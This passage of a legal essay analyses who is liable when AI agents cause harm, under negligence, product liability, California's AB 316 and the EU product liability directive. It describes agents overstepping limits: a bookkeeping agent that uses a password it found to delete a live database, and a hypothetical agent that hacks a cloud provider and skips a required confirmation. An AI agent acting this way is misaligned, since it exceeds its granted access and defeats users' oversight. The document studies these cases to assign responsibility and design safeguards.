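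The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a servant on a frolic has left the job for private purposes, such as visiting a friend. An agent has no private life, so a court can only measure how far it strayed. The bookkeeper's agent was still trying to clear out records, which makes the deletion look like a detour, and an employer would be liable for a detour even if the employee had disobeyed orders. The user's side would therefore be liable for the deletion under the employee analogy but not under the contractor analogy, and the facts don't settle which of the two the software resembles more. Even if the deletion were a frolic, the user would still be responsible for their own carelessness.

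### Contracts made by software

Under American law, software can bind its user to a contract that the user has not reviewed. This rule comes mainly from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule but requires that the software's action be legally attributable to the person it binds. Neither law settles how far an agent must depart from its instructions before its act is no longer attributable to the user.

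The model law also has an error-correction rule. Suppose the bookkeeper orders a printer from Northgate's automated shop and types 11 instead of 1. The bookkeeper can cancel the effect of the mistake if the shop's software gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The bookkeeper must tell Northgate promptly after learning of the error, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. A seller cannot remove this protection by contract, but it can usually avoid such cancellations by showing a review page before payment.

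Now suppose the bookkeeper's own agent orders the eleven printers. The rule covers an error that an individual makes when dealing with someone else's software, and here the individual made no error. If Northgate showed a review page, the agent clicked through it, so no human saw the opportunity to correct the order. The bookkeeper would probably have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which is more likely to help if the seller knew or should have known that something was wrong. An order of eleven printers for a small office might raise suspicion, but a dozen eggs for $31.43, which Riedl and Desai cite as a real purchase by a shopping agent, probably would not.

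Frankfurt Kurnit questions whether a consumer has received notice of the terms of use, or given informed consent to them, when the consumer's agent clicks "I agree". It would be odd to let the consumer keep the purchase but reject every term that came with it. There is a stronger case for excusing the consumer from a term nobody would expect, such as an automatic renewal at a much higher price.

### Care in using an agent

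Negligence concerns what the user did, so it doesn't require deciding what kind of worker an agent resembles. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, thinks it is well suited to users who know an agent's risks and use it recklessly anyway. One common guide is the Learned Hand test, named after an American judge, which treats failing to take a precaution as careless if the precaution would have cost less than the loss it could be expected to prevent.

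Judging the user starts with their choice of tool. A user who gives an agent a job its maker advises against has a weak defense if harm results, while one who uses a bookkeeping agent for bookkeeping can reasonably rely on its description. A business may also be expected to check the vendor and test the agent on copies of the business's data.

The wording of an instruction is a less reliable sign of carelessness. People use agents to avoid spelling out every step, and "clear out the old test records" would be a normal request to a colleague. In the invented replay, naming the folder prevented most of the deletions, which is evidence that clearer wording would have helped. But the bookkeeper did not have those results beforehand, and negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have foreseen. An instruction to finish the job "whatever it takes" would be much easier to criticise.

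An agent's access is usually a better basis for blame, because a user can understand it without understanding language models. An agent with access to one folder can do less damage than one with an administrator's password, whatever goes wrong inside the agent. For the bookkeeper's task, the agent had access to one shared folder. Whoever saved a working password there took a risk, because an untrustworthy employee could have used it just as easily.

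How closely a user must supervise an agent depends on how long the task runs and whether its effects are reversible. Less than two minutes passed between the bookkeeper's instruction and the deletion command, and no reasonable user would have been watching the screen throughout. The anonymous operator of crabby-rathbun left an agent publishing under its own account for days, and so had more reason to check on it. A user who has had a warning is also expected to supervise more closely. If the agent had deleted the wrong folder the week before and the bookkeeper had carried on as usual, the bookkeeper would have little excuse.

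The standard of care will probably become stricter. Frankfurt Kurnit expects that deploying a fairly autonomous system with little oversight may later count as negligent, even if it looks reasonable today. Well-publicised accidents speed this up, because a business that sells a similar agent afterwards can no longer claim that the danger was unknown.

### What an approval proves

A user who approves a harmful action has accepted responsibility for it if the screen described that particular action in words the user could follow, and the user had the time and knowledge to object. "Permanently delete the database client-live?" would meet this standard for the bookkeeper. A line of code above an "Allow" button would not meet it for the bookkeeper, though it might for a database engineer.

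Approval fatigue weakens any inference from a user's approval. Yao notes that users may get used to confirmation gates and calls for experiments. Medicine has had a similar problem for decades. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues reported that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of computerized drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were justified, but people who see mostly irrelevant alerts learn to dismiss them all.

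Suppose an agent asks its user for 200 approvals a day, and one request in 10,000 is dangerous. Reading each request for 20 seconds would take 67 minutes a day, and a dangerous one would appear about every 50 working days. Most users would soon stop reading. Their clicks would then be very weak evidence of what they knew or accepted, and somewhat stronger evidence of what the deployer knew or accepted, since its own records would show how quickly people were clicking.

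Fatigue also affects whether a confirmation gate is worth having. Suppose a deployer expects one deletion task in 20,000 to destroy $100,000 worth of data, an average loss of $5 per task. A confirmation takes 30 seconds of an employee's time, which costs about 33 cents at $40 an hour. If users catch half of the bad deletions, the gate saves $2.50 per task, well above its cost. If fatigue reduces that to one in twenty, the gate saves only 25 cents, less than it costs. Under the Learned Hand test, a careful deployer would therefore ask for confirmation rarely, mainly for actions that are irreversible or affect outsiders.

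A user's choice of an autonomous mode, in which the agent stops asking for confirmation, calls for a similar inquiry. Yao would hold that choice against the user if it was informed, specific and proportionate to the risk. Allowing an agent to send routine replies does not mean allowing it to invent accusations against a third party. A user who knowingly runs a risk may lose some or all of a claim for their own damage, but cannot accept a risk on behalf of a client who never heard of the agent. In the bookkeeper's task, confirmation was off by default, so the setting is weak evidence of what the bookkeeper chose.

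### Consumers, professionals and firms

Herbosch argues that a user's accountability should scale with their capacity to make an informed decision about deploying the AI. A doctor who knows how often a diagnostic tool is wrong and treats a patient solely on its answer would therefore be more accountable than a passenger in an autonomous car, who can do little with a description of its error rates. Herbosch would also hold a person partly accountable for replacing a lawyer with ChatGPT despite explicit warnings, which suggests that consumers do not escape responsibility altogether. However, a warning buried in the terms of use gives them little basis for an informed decision.

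Professionals have a duty to examine advice before acting on it. Yao would apply this duty to a lawyer who files a brief with invented cases, as in *Mata v. Avianca*. If the software marked its citations as unverified and the lawyer filed them anyway, the lawyer is mainly at fault. If the software presented them as real decisions from a legal database, the developer may share the blame for misleading a user who relied on it. Even then, the lawyer would probably still bear some blame, because checking that a case exists is so basic to legal work.

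A firm can do things that none of its employees can do alone, such as testing an agent, limiting its access across the whole business, and training staff. It can therefore be negligent even if the employee who typed the instruction was not. It must also pay for the employee's negligence in the course of the job. This is ordinary vicarious liability and doesn't depend on any theory about software.

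### Chatbots and AI summaries

Deployers have already lost several cases, mostly over false statements rather than actions. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. According to the Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), the airline refused the discount because its policy required passengers to apply before flying. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and that Moffatt should have followed a link to the correct policy. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees.

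The Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany reached a similar result in May 2026. A beauty clinic's chatbot had falsely told consumers that two doctors were specialists in aesthetic medicine. According to Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, the court treated the answers as the clinic's own conduct. It allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that the two decisions may point towards companies being, in effect, strictly liable for what their chatbots tell people. That may be too strong for Moffatt's case. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which requires carelessness, and held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It is also a small-claims body whose decisions do not bind other courts. The case does establish fairly well that a business cannot avoid responsibility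 for its own software by describing it as a separate entity.

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop spreading false claims about two publishers through its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results (LG München I, 2026). The summaries had confused the publishers with unrelated companies and connected them with scams, although none of the linked pages made that connection. The court concluded that these claims were Google's own statements, because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms. German law is more lenient with ordinary search engines, which usually have to act only after notice of an obvious violation.

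Google argued that users could check the links. The court replied that a publisher is responsible for a headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article would correct it. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) adds that, according to studies, users almost never click on the sources. The court also thought the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to treat them as unreliable and check each link.

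Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, sees the Munich ruling as converging with decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. But four days later, a Berlin court ruled the other way. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims on the grounds that users understand AI search summaries as drawn from other people's websites. Google has announced an appeal in the Munich case, according to Security Management.

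The Munich decision is of limited use to the bookkeeper's client. It concerned an order to stop, for which German law does not require fault, whereas the client wants compensation for harm already done. The court's reasoning about control is more useful, because the software firm set the default for confirmation, just as Google set up the AI that wrote the summaries.

### The vendor as the employer's agent

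In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleged discrimination by Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants. A federal court in California allowed the claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers who used its platform. Frankfurt Kurnit considers the case significant because it suggests that an AI vendor, and not only its customer, can be directly liable for discrimination.

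The agent in this theory is best understood as Workday, a company that can agree to do a task and can pay a judgment. This avoids treating software as a legal agent, and it supports treating the software firm as the bookkeeper's contractor. But the court was deciding whether the claims could go forward, not whether Workday had discriminated. American discrimination statutes also expressly cover an employer's agents, and a client suing in negligence has no such provision.

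### The FTC chair and California's AB 316

According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 that existing product liability and consumer protection law should be tried before anyone considered new powers. He also accused companies of describing agents in human terms to escape liability for what the companies had caused. Ferguson said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?"

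The remark is a good reply to a company that blames its chatbot. It fits the bookkeeper's agent less well, because that agent did something nobody had told it to do, and calling it a tool does not show whether the bookkeeper or the software firm misused it. The remark also comes from a speech, which is not a binding rule. The FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR by early October, but a private client cannot sue for $100,000 through an FTC investigation.

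California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Under the law, codified as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, they can still raise any other affirmative defense and present evidence about causation, foreseeability or the comparative fault of any other person or entity.

| Argument in the bookkeeper's case | Under AB 316 |
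|---|---|
| "The agent did this by itself, so we are not liable." | Barred, for the bookkeeper as well as the companies. |
| "The bookkeeper would have approved the deletion anyway." | Allowed, as evidence about causation. |
| "Nobody could have foreseen that it would use a password from an unrelated file." | Allowed, as evidence about foreseeability. |
| "The client should have kept a separate backup." | Allowed, as evidence of the client's fault. |
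| "The model company trained the model badly." | Allowed, as evidence of another company's fault. |

The first and third arguments are closely related. A defendant can still describe everything the agent did on its own, but only to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, not that the agent's autonomy is an excuse. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the bill because they feared that courts might exclude all evidence about an AI system. According to the California Legislature, the Senate amended the bill to clarify which defenses remained.

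The law may not change much. The Senate Rules Committee knew of no defendant who had used the barred defense successfully, and Baker Botts, an American law firm, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Its main practical effect may be to spare plaintiffs an expensive hearing over an argument that would probably have failed.

### The bookkeeper and the software firm

The bookkeeper's fault is slight. The instruction was vague but ordinary, the agent's permission covered one folder, and the bookkeeper never saw a warning or approved a deletion. A more careful person might have asked for a list of the records first, particularly in an office that holds clients' data, but nothing in the task suggested that the agent could reach a live database. The employer would be responsible for any carelessness by the bookkeeper, and may also be at fault itself if it tolerated passwords in shared folders.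 The client, as the employer's customer, may also have a claim under their contract.

The software firm's conduct is much harder to defend than the bookkeeper's. It sold an agent that could delete things and set it not to ask first. It was better placed than the bookkeeper to know that agents try another route when they are blocked, and after the PocketOS deletion it could hardly call this kind of accident unforeseeable. A single confirmation prompt before an irreversible deletion would have taken little effort and would not have tired users with repeated requests. Whether the same choices make the product legally defective is a separate question.

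The client may still have trouble suing the firm for negligence, because courts often refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial loss and disagree about whether deleted data counts as damaged property. This may limit what the client can recover, but it has no bearing on whether the firm acted carefully.

If the bookkeeper had switched confirmation off after a plain warning that the agent might delete live data, much of the blame would move to the bookkeeper. The firm would still have to explain, though, why its agent could use a password that nobody had given it.

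## Judging the product and its developer

Product liability concerns the agent itself, so the client can argue that the software firm sold a defective product without showing that anyone there was careless. The client also doesn't need to have bought the agent. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) explains that American law lets anyone harmed by a product sue any business in its supply chain, which here includes the company that supplied the model. The client must still show that the agent is a product, that it had a recognised kind of defect, and that the law compensates this kind of loss.

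### Whether an agent is a product

American product liability developed around physical goods. The American Law Institute's 1998 *Restatement* on the subject excludes services, even commercial ones. However, UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* points out that the notes to the *Restatement* mention many commentators who wanted courts to treat software as a product. Gabison and Xian think software has features of both products and services. They suggest that agents become more like services as they gain autonomy, so negligence and vicarious liability may suit them better.

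That seems doubtful for an agent like the bookkeeper's. The software firm sells the same code and default settings to every customer, so one fault can cause the same accident in thousands of offices, just as a badly designed brake can in thousands of cars. More autonomy also gives the user less chance to catch the fault, so it is an odd reason to apply a rule that is easier on the seller.

The leading American decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her fourteen-year-old son, who had become attached to a companion chatbot, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for those arising from ideas or expressions within it. Courts had drawn a similar line for books. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit refused to treat a mushroom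 encyclopedia as a product, although two readers who relied on it had eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants.

The bookkeeper's client has the easier case under this distinction, because a missing confirmation gate is a feature of the software and deleting a database expresses nothing. Shambaugh's case would be harder, because he objects both to a feature, the agent's ability to publish without review, and to the article's content.

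*Garcia* is weaker authority than its fame suggests, because it was one trial judge's ruling on whether the case could continue and does not bind other courts. Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would classify AI systems as products under federal law.

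### Manufacturing defects

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. The usual example is a bottle that leaves the factory with a crack. The injured person only has to compare the bottle with its intended design, and doesn't need to propose a better design.

The missing confirmation gate is not a defect of this kind, because the software firm meant confirmation to be off. If the setting had been on and a bug had let the deletion through anyway, the client could point to a departure from the design. The same reasoning applies to an over-broad permission. The bookkeeper's agent had permission to delete files in one folder, yet it could connect to an outside database. That was a departure from the design only if the firm had built a restriction on the agent's connections and the restriction failed.

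A model that uses credentials nobody gave it is harder to classify. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, concedes that the distinction between design and manufacturing defects does not fit AI neatly, but argues that inadequate training data should count as a manufacturing defect. On this view, the client could argue that the model company intended its model to use only credentials the model was given, and that poor training data made it behave otherwise.

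It is hard to show that a model departs from its intended design. Every copy has the same tendency, so there is no sound copy to compare it with. One bad run does not prove a departure either, since the same model left the database alone in some runs of the invented replay. The best evidence of the intended design would probably be the developer's published rules for the model's behaviour. But relying on those rules would make a developer that promised very little safer from lawsuits than one that published strict rules and sometimes fell short of them. It seems better to ask directly whether the model and the software around it had a reasonable design.

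### Two tests for a design defect

Under the *Restatement*, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. This involves weighing the alternative's cost and its effect on the product's usefulness, so it resembles negligence, as Gabison and Xian note. Under the older consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. States differ over which test to use. California accepts either, but in 1994 its Supreme Court limited the consumer-expectation test to cases in which people can judge a product's safety from everyday experience.

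The obvious alternative to leaving out the gate was to turn on the confirmation setting that the firm's software already had. Yao points out that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex already use approval rules for risky technical operations, so the firm would have trouble arguing that a gate is impractical. Causation is harder to prove, because the gate helped in the replay only when the bookkeeper refused the deletion.

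A block on unfamiliar credentials would be a better alternative because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. The agent software would refuse to submit any password that the user or an administrator had not assigned to the task. In the earlier figures, the average loss is $5 per deletion task. Suppose the block prevents nine-tenths of that loss, saving $4.50 per task, but interrupts one legitimate task in a hundred. If each interruption takes ten minutes of an employee's time, or $6.67 at $40 an hour, the block costs about 7 cents per task. Even if it interrupted one task in five, it would cost only $1.33 per task. The client's lawyer should probably put this alternative ahead of the gate.

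The PocketOS deletion is a clearer example of an over-broad permission, because a Railway token meant for work on web domains could also delete the live database. Alternative designs would include tokens limited to one type of action or a delay before deletion. Railway later adopted a delay, but American evidence rules generally bar using a later repair to prove that the original design was defective. A court may admit evidence of the repair if the company disputes that the repair was feasible. Such a claim would be against Railway, as the tool provider, even though the agent chose to use the token.

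The consumer-expectation test looks promising for the client. Few people would expect an agent told to clear out test records to take a password from an unrelated file and delete a live database. But a court might decide that ordinary people have no basis for judging how a language model should handle credentials. The test is also awkward for a new technology because each well-publicised accident lowers people's expectations. Someone who has read about PocketOS may expect agents to delete databases now and then. A cheap and effective block would still count as a reasonable alternative, even if the public had come to expect such accidents.

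### Warnings

A product can also be defective because it lacks a reasonable warning or instruction that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The software firm could have warned about the missing gate by displaying "This agent deletes files without asking" when the bookkeeper's office set up the agent. The screen that creates a token could warn about an over-broad permission by listing everything the token can do. A failure-to-warn claim needs evidence like Crane's statement that PocketOS would not knowingly have stored such a powerful token.

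A warning about credentials would have to be specific. "The agent may use any password it finds in files it can read" might have led someone to check a shared folder for passwords, but "AI can make mistakes" would not have. Even a good warning would have reached only the bookkeeper's office. The client never saw the product and had no chance to protect itself. Under the *Restatement*'s commentary, a warning is also generally no substitute for a safer design that the seller could reasonably have adopted.

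The model company has a stronger argument about warnings, because its customer is another software business. Yao draws on prescription drug cases, in which an adequate warning to the doctor can satisfy the manufacturer's duty to warn the patient. Similarly, a developer that gives professionals enough information about a system's uncertainty, sources and scope can leave the checking to them. If the model company had told the software firm that the model sometimes uses credentials it finds, the firm would have been in a good position to add a block, unlike the bookkeeper, who had no say over how the product worked.

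### Misuse and later modification

A manufacturer has to design for the ways people use a product, including some careless ones. A chair should survive someone standing on it to change a light bulb. By the same reasoning, the software firm should expect vague instructions, passwords in shared folders and users who approve requests without reading them. But it need not expect every use. If a hospital connected the bookkeeping agent to its drug pumps, the firm could reasonably say it did not have to design for that.

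Changes to a product after its sale can shift responsibility away from the manufacturer. In 1980 New York's highest court ruled for the maker of a plastic-moulding machine that injured a worker after an employer had cut a hole in its safety gate. But in 1998, in a case about a meat grinder, the same court held that a manufacturer could still be liable for failing to warn about the danger of removing a guard.

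A user who turns off confirmation in the agent's own menu has not modified the product in this sense, because the software firm designed the switch. Retraining an open model to delete things without asking is much closer to cutting a hole in the gate. Add-ons are harder to judge. A firm that invites customers to connect outside tools should expect some of those tools to have dangerous powers, but it might not be responsible for a tool that a customer rewrote to get around its checks.

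### The company that supplied the model

The company that makes a component is not automatically liable for the whole product. Under the *Restatement*, it is liable if the component was defective, or if the company substantially participated in integrating the component and the integration made the finished product defective. A screw manufacturer does not have to inspect every chair that contains its screws, but it may be liable if it helped design a chair that collapses.

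In *Garcia*, the judge applied this rule to a language model and allowed a claim against Google to continue on the theory that it had substantially participated in integrating its models into Character Technologies' app. A company that merely sells access to a general model is much less exposed to such a claim than one whose engineers help a customer choose the agent's tools and default settings.

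The client might still argue that the model was defective before anyone built an agent around it. An investigator could test this by repeating the replay with several comparable models and the rest of the software unchanged. If the original model deleted the database in 14 of 20 runs and each of the others did so in one or none, that would be good evidence that a safer model was possible. If they all deleted it about as often, the client should direct its claim mainly at the software firm, which knew or could have found out what such models do and gave one the ability to delete data.

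### Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard

Existing design tests leave a jury to decide which safeguards an agent should have. Yao proposes a more definite list, called the Reasonable Agent standard:

- Before any high-risk action, the agent describes it and obtains confirmation.
- When the agent gives advice that someone might rely on, it shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
- During a long or sensitive task, the system checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goals. This could involve renewing its permissions, limiting its tool calls or having a separate program evaluate its work.
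- The developer or deployer keeps tamper-evident logs.

Yao would apply these safeguards at points that matter legally as well as technically. A coding agent may ask before running a command, but a careful developer should also make it ask before signing a contract or publishing an accusation. The standard is attractive mainly because a court can check for these features by examining the product's code, logs and interface, without having to decide what a reasonable language model would have written.

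The software firm would fail on confirmation. It also appears to have had no check to stop the agent from logging in to an outside database during a task about files in one folder.

Yao acknowledges that the standard needs testing because of approval fatigue, and because displays of uncertainty may overload users and repeated checks may encourage them to work around the controls. This matters because the standard's advantage in court is that it depends on whether features are present. A firm could install a gate that everyone clicks through and then present it as proof of reasonable care. I would therefore want evidence that a safeguard works on ordinary users before giving a firm much credit for having it. The list also omits the simplest remedy for the bookkeeper's accident, a block on unassigned credentials, though this might count as a way of keeping the agent within its task.

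Vladeck, a law professor whose 2014 article Yao discusses, disagrees at a more basic level. He argued that advanced AI undermines the usual assumptions about principals and agents so thoroughly that strict liability may be the only stable rule. Under that rule, a developer whose product had every feature on the list could still be liable. Yao replies that courts can use interaction logs to keep inquiring into fault, but accepts that strict liability serves victims better where such evidence is truly unavailable. The list helps in judging a design under either approach, but satisfying it should not be a complete defense.

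### Who is liable under the EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) removes the doubt about software by expressly including it in the definition of a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December, which had left products launched on that day under neither the old directive nor the new one. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

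The main defendant is the manufacturer, which includes a business that puts its own name on a product someone else made. The software firm would be the agent's manufacturer even if a contractor had written all the code. Its liability extends to defective components it integrated, so an injured person could sue the firm even if the defect were in the model company's model.

The model company may be liable too, as the manufacturer of a component. The directive's definition of a component includes a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions, so a model that runs on the developer's own servers should qualify. The model company is liable only if the model was defective and made the agent defective. It escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the agent's design or the software firm's instructions, and it would presumably blame the missing gate. If both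 companies are liable, the injured person can recover the whole loss from either.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue its importer or authorised representative. If no responsible business in the EU can be identified, a distributor can become liable if it fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. These rules don't make someone liable merely for using an agent. But a business counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies an agent outside the original manufacturer's control and then sells it or puts it into service. Retraining a model to delete data without asking could count as a substantial modification because it creates a new hazard.

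### What counts as a defect in the EU

Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. This resembles the American consumer-expectation test, but the word "entitled" lets a court decide that people deserve better than they have come to expect, so a run of accidents does not lower the standard. The injured person has no formal duty to propose an alternative design, though proposing a cheap one would surely help.

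Courts must consider all the circumstances, and several of those listed in the directive apply readily to agents. Reasonably foreseeable use would include approving a request without reading it, which counts against a firm that relies only on an approval step. Cybersecurity requirements and the foreseeable effects of connected products are relevant when an agent has broader permissions than it needs. The product's ability to keep learning after its sale is relevant when an agent starts using credentials in new ways, although a model may also do this without learning anything new. Releasing a better version does not by itself make the earlier one defective.

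### Updates and continuing control

A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. The directive removes this defense when the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates itself or through another company, so the exception covers nearly any commercial agent that runs online.

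Suppose the software firm released version 2.8 before anyone knew that agents would use passwords they found in unrelated files. After the PocketOS deletion, the firm could have sent every customer an update that stopped agents from using credentials they had not been assigned. If it did nothing and the agent then destroyed someone's family records, the firm could not defend itself by pointing to the state of the product at release. Another defense protects manufacturers from liability for defects that scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed, but that includes knowledge gained while the product remains under the manufacturer's control.

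The position of agents already on sale is less clear. The old directive continues to apply to products placed on the market before 9 December, and lawyers have long argued about whether it covers software that is not part of a physical product. A minor update in 2027 probably won't bring an older agent under the new rules, but a substantial modification might, so a product's exact launch date and the size of each later change could matter.

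### When a careless user contributed

Under Article 13, a third party's act or omission that contributed to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. Suppose the deleted database had contained a private person's family records. If the agent was defective, the software firm would owe that person full compensation even if the bookkeeper had given a reckless instruction. The firm could then try to recover part of the money from the bookkeeper's employer under national law, but it would bear the loss if the employer had no money.

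The same carelessness has a different effect when the user is the victim. If the bookkeeper had ignored a plain warning and lost family photographs, a court could reduce or refuse the bookkeeper's compensation. It could do the same if the careless person was someone the victim was legally responsible for. The private owner of the family records might also lose some compensation for having no backup, if the court considered that a fault.

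Article 13 also covers cases where someone plants a malicious instruction in a file. It is probably most valuable in these cases, because the attacker will often be impossible to find. But the rule applies only if a defect in the product helped cause the damage. If a well-designed agent clearly described the deletion and the bookkeeper deliberately approved it, the software firm would owe nothing under the directive.

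### National laws so far

Member states had to bring the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while twelve other states had drafts. Hungary's act appeared in its official journal on 16 December 2025, nearly a year before the deadline, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* (2026).

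Germany followed in October, when the Bundestag passed its law. The vote had been scheduled for 8 October, according to Hausding (2026) in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) describes the law as the first comprehensive reform of German product liability since 1989. The government's bill covered AI systems and cloud software but not bare source code, according to an April presentation by the medical technology association BVMed (2026). Austria was much further behind, and its parliament still had no government bill on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

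The delay matters because a directive generally cannot impose duties on a private company until national law does. Someone injured in a country that is late may have to rely on the old rules, interpreted as far as possible in line with the new ones. The national laws should end up similar, since states may depart from the directive only where it allows them to. For example, they may choose whether manufacturers can defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect. Reed Smith notes that Finland will not allow this defense, while Germany keeps it for most products.

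### Losses that product liability does not cover

A client may have no product liability claim even when the agent was clearly defective. In the United States, the economic loss rule keeps most purely financial losses out of tort law. In 1986 the Supreme Court applied the rule to ship turbines that had malfunctioned and damaged only themselves, so the companies that had chartered the ships could not sue the turbine maker in tort. The Court left such losses to contract law because the parties to a contract can set a product's price according to who bears the risk that it fails. A related rule limits claims by third parties. In 1927 the Court refused to compensate a company that had lost the use of a chartered ship when a dry dock damaged the propeller, because the company did not own the propeller.

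The client's database was not part of the agent, so the turbine rule does not by itself defeat the claim. If the database counts as the client's property, the client can seek the $100,000 as a loss caused by damage to that property. Otherwise the loss is purely financial, and many states would probably reject the claim in both negligence and product liability.

Courts have disagreed, often in insurance disputes, about whether data is property that can be damaged. In 2000 a federal court in Arizona held that a company had suffered physical damage when a power cut wiped programming from its computers. Three years later the Fourth Circuit held that data and software were not tangible property under America Online's liability policy. Neither decision settles a tort claim, and the result will depend on the state, but the client should expect the software firm to cite the Fourth Circuit. The Arizona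 court's view seems more sensible to me, since a business that loses its only copy of a database has lost something it owned and used, much as if someone had burned its paper files.

The EU limits are clearer and worse for the client. Only a natural person can be an injured person under the directive, so a company has no claim. A self-employed client qualifies but cannot recover for data used for professional purposes. Damage to physical property is excluded only if the owner used it *exclusively* for work. The exclusion for data lacks that word, so damage to a laptop used both at home and at work would be covered, but damage to a database with the same mixed use probably would not.

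The limits would exclude many of the incidents described so far, if they had happened in the EU under the new rules.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A company loses its client database | No. Companies cannot claim. |
| A self-employed person loses a client database | No. The data was for professional use. |
| A law professor loses a year of lecture notes | Probably not, for the same reason. |
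| Heyneman gets a bill for a sponsorship | No. He lost money but suffered no damage to property or data. |
| A private person loses family photographs | Yes, if a defect destroyed the files. |
| A chatbot user suffers psychological injury | Yes, if it is medically recognised and a defect caused it. |

The directive therefore suits companion chatbots much better than office agents. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), businesses that sell agents under their own brand are likewise liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. The ban on contract terms that limit liability doesn't help the client either, because it applies only to claims that the directive covers.

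The client can still sue under national contract and negligence law. Its contract is with the bookkeeper's employer, which had far less control over the agent's design than the software firm. Whether the client can sue the software firm for negligence depends on the country. A separate proposed directive on AI liability might have made such claims easier, but the European Commission withdrew it. In October 2026, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. Lawmakers were split over whether to bring such rules back, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

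## Who must prove what when records are missing

If the client sues over the deleted database, the client has to prove the claim, a duty lawyers call the burden of proof. In most civil cases, this means showing that each essential fact is more likely true than not, so a claimant whose evidence only equals the other side's loses. In the bookkeeper's case, an American court would usually divide the burden like this.

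| Point in dispute | Who must prove it | Who has the best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted the database | The client | The company that hosts the database |
| The agent asked nobody for approval | The client | The software firm |
| A block on unassigned passwords would have prevented the loss | The client | The software firm and the model company |
| The loss was $100,000 | The client | The client |
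| The bookkeeper approved the deletion and shares the blame | The software firm | The software firm |
| A separate backup would have cut the loss to $20,000 | The software firm | The client |

A client with a good claim could therefore lose because the software firm kept poor records.

IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) reports that a group of Singapore lawyers disagreed about how new this problem is. Some thought it nearly impossible to prove what went wrong inside a trained model, partly because nobody can say how many training examples would have been enough. Others replied that courts already deal with difficult evidence and could adapt. The second group seems right about the bookkeeper's case, which depends mostly on a setting, a file and a missing prompt, because any competent engineer could read those records if somebody had kept them.

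In the group's example, a user called Alice tells her agent to ask before taking any high-impact action, then tells it to book a class that opens at midnight. The agent can't access the document with her details, so it hacks the cloud provider that stores it. In its written reasoning, the agent mentions the rule about asking but adds that Alice is asleep and the class may fill up. Alice can use this reasoning to argue that a clearer instruction would have made no difference, although it may not reflect the model's real reasons. If the record is missing, the agent's provider can blame her wording.

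### Letters, disclosure and trade secrets

The client should start by writing to everyone who has relevant records and telling them to keep those records. In American federal courts, Perkins Coie explains, the duty to preserve evidence begins when a party reasonably anticipates litigation, and a letter makes that date hard to dispute. The recipient must then suspend any routine deletion that would destroy relevant records (a "litigation hold"). A useful letter would go to the software firm, the model company, the bookkeeper's employer and the database host. It would list the log, settings, system prompt, model version and approval screens, because a firm might otherwise save the log but overwrite the prompt.

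Once the lawsuit is under way, each side can use American discovery to demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath, provided the demands are proportionate to the case. The client can also subpoena companies it has not sued. But fees for lawyers and technical experts could easily use up much of a $100,000 claim.

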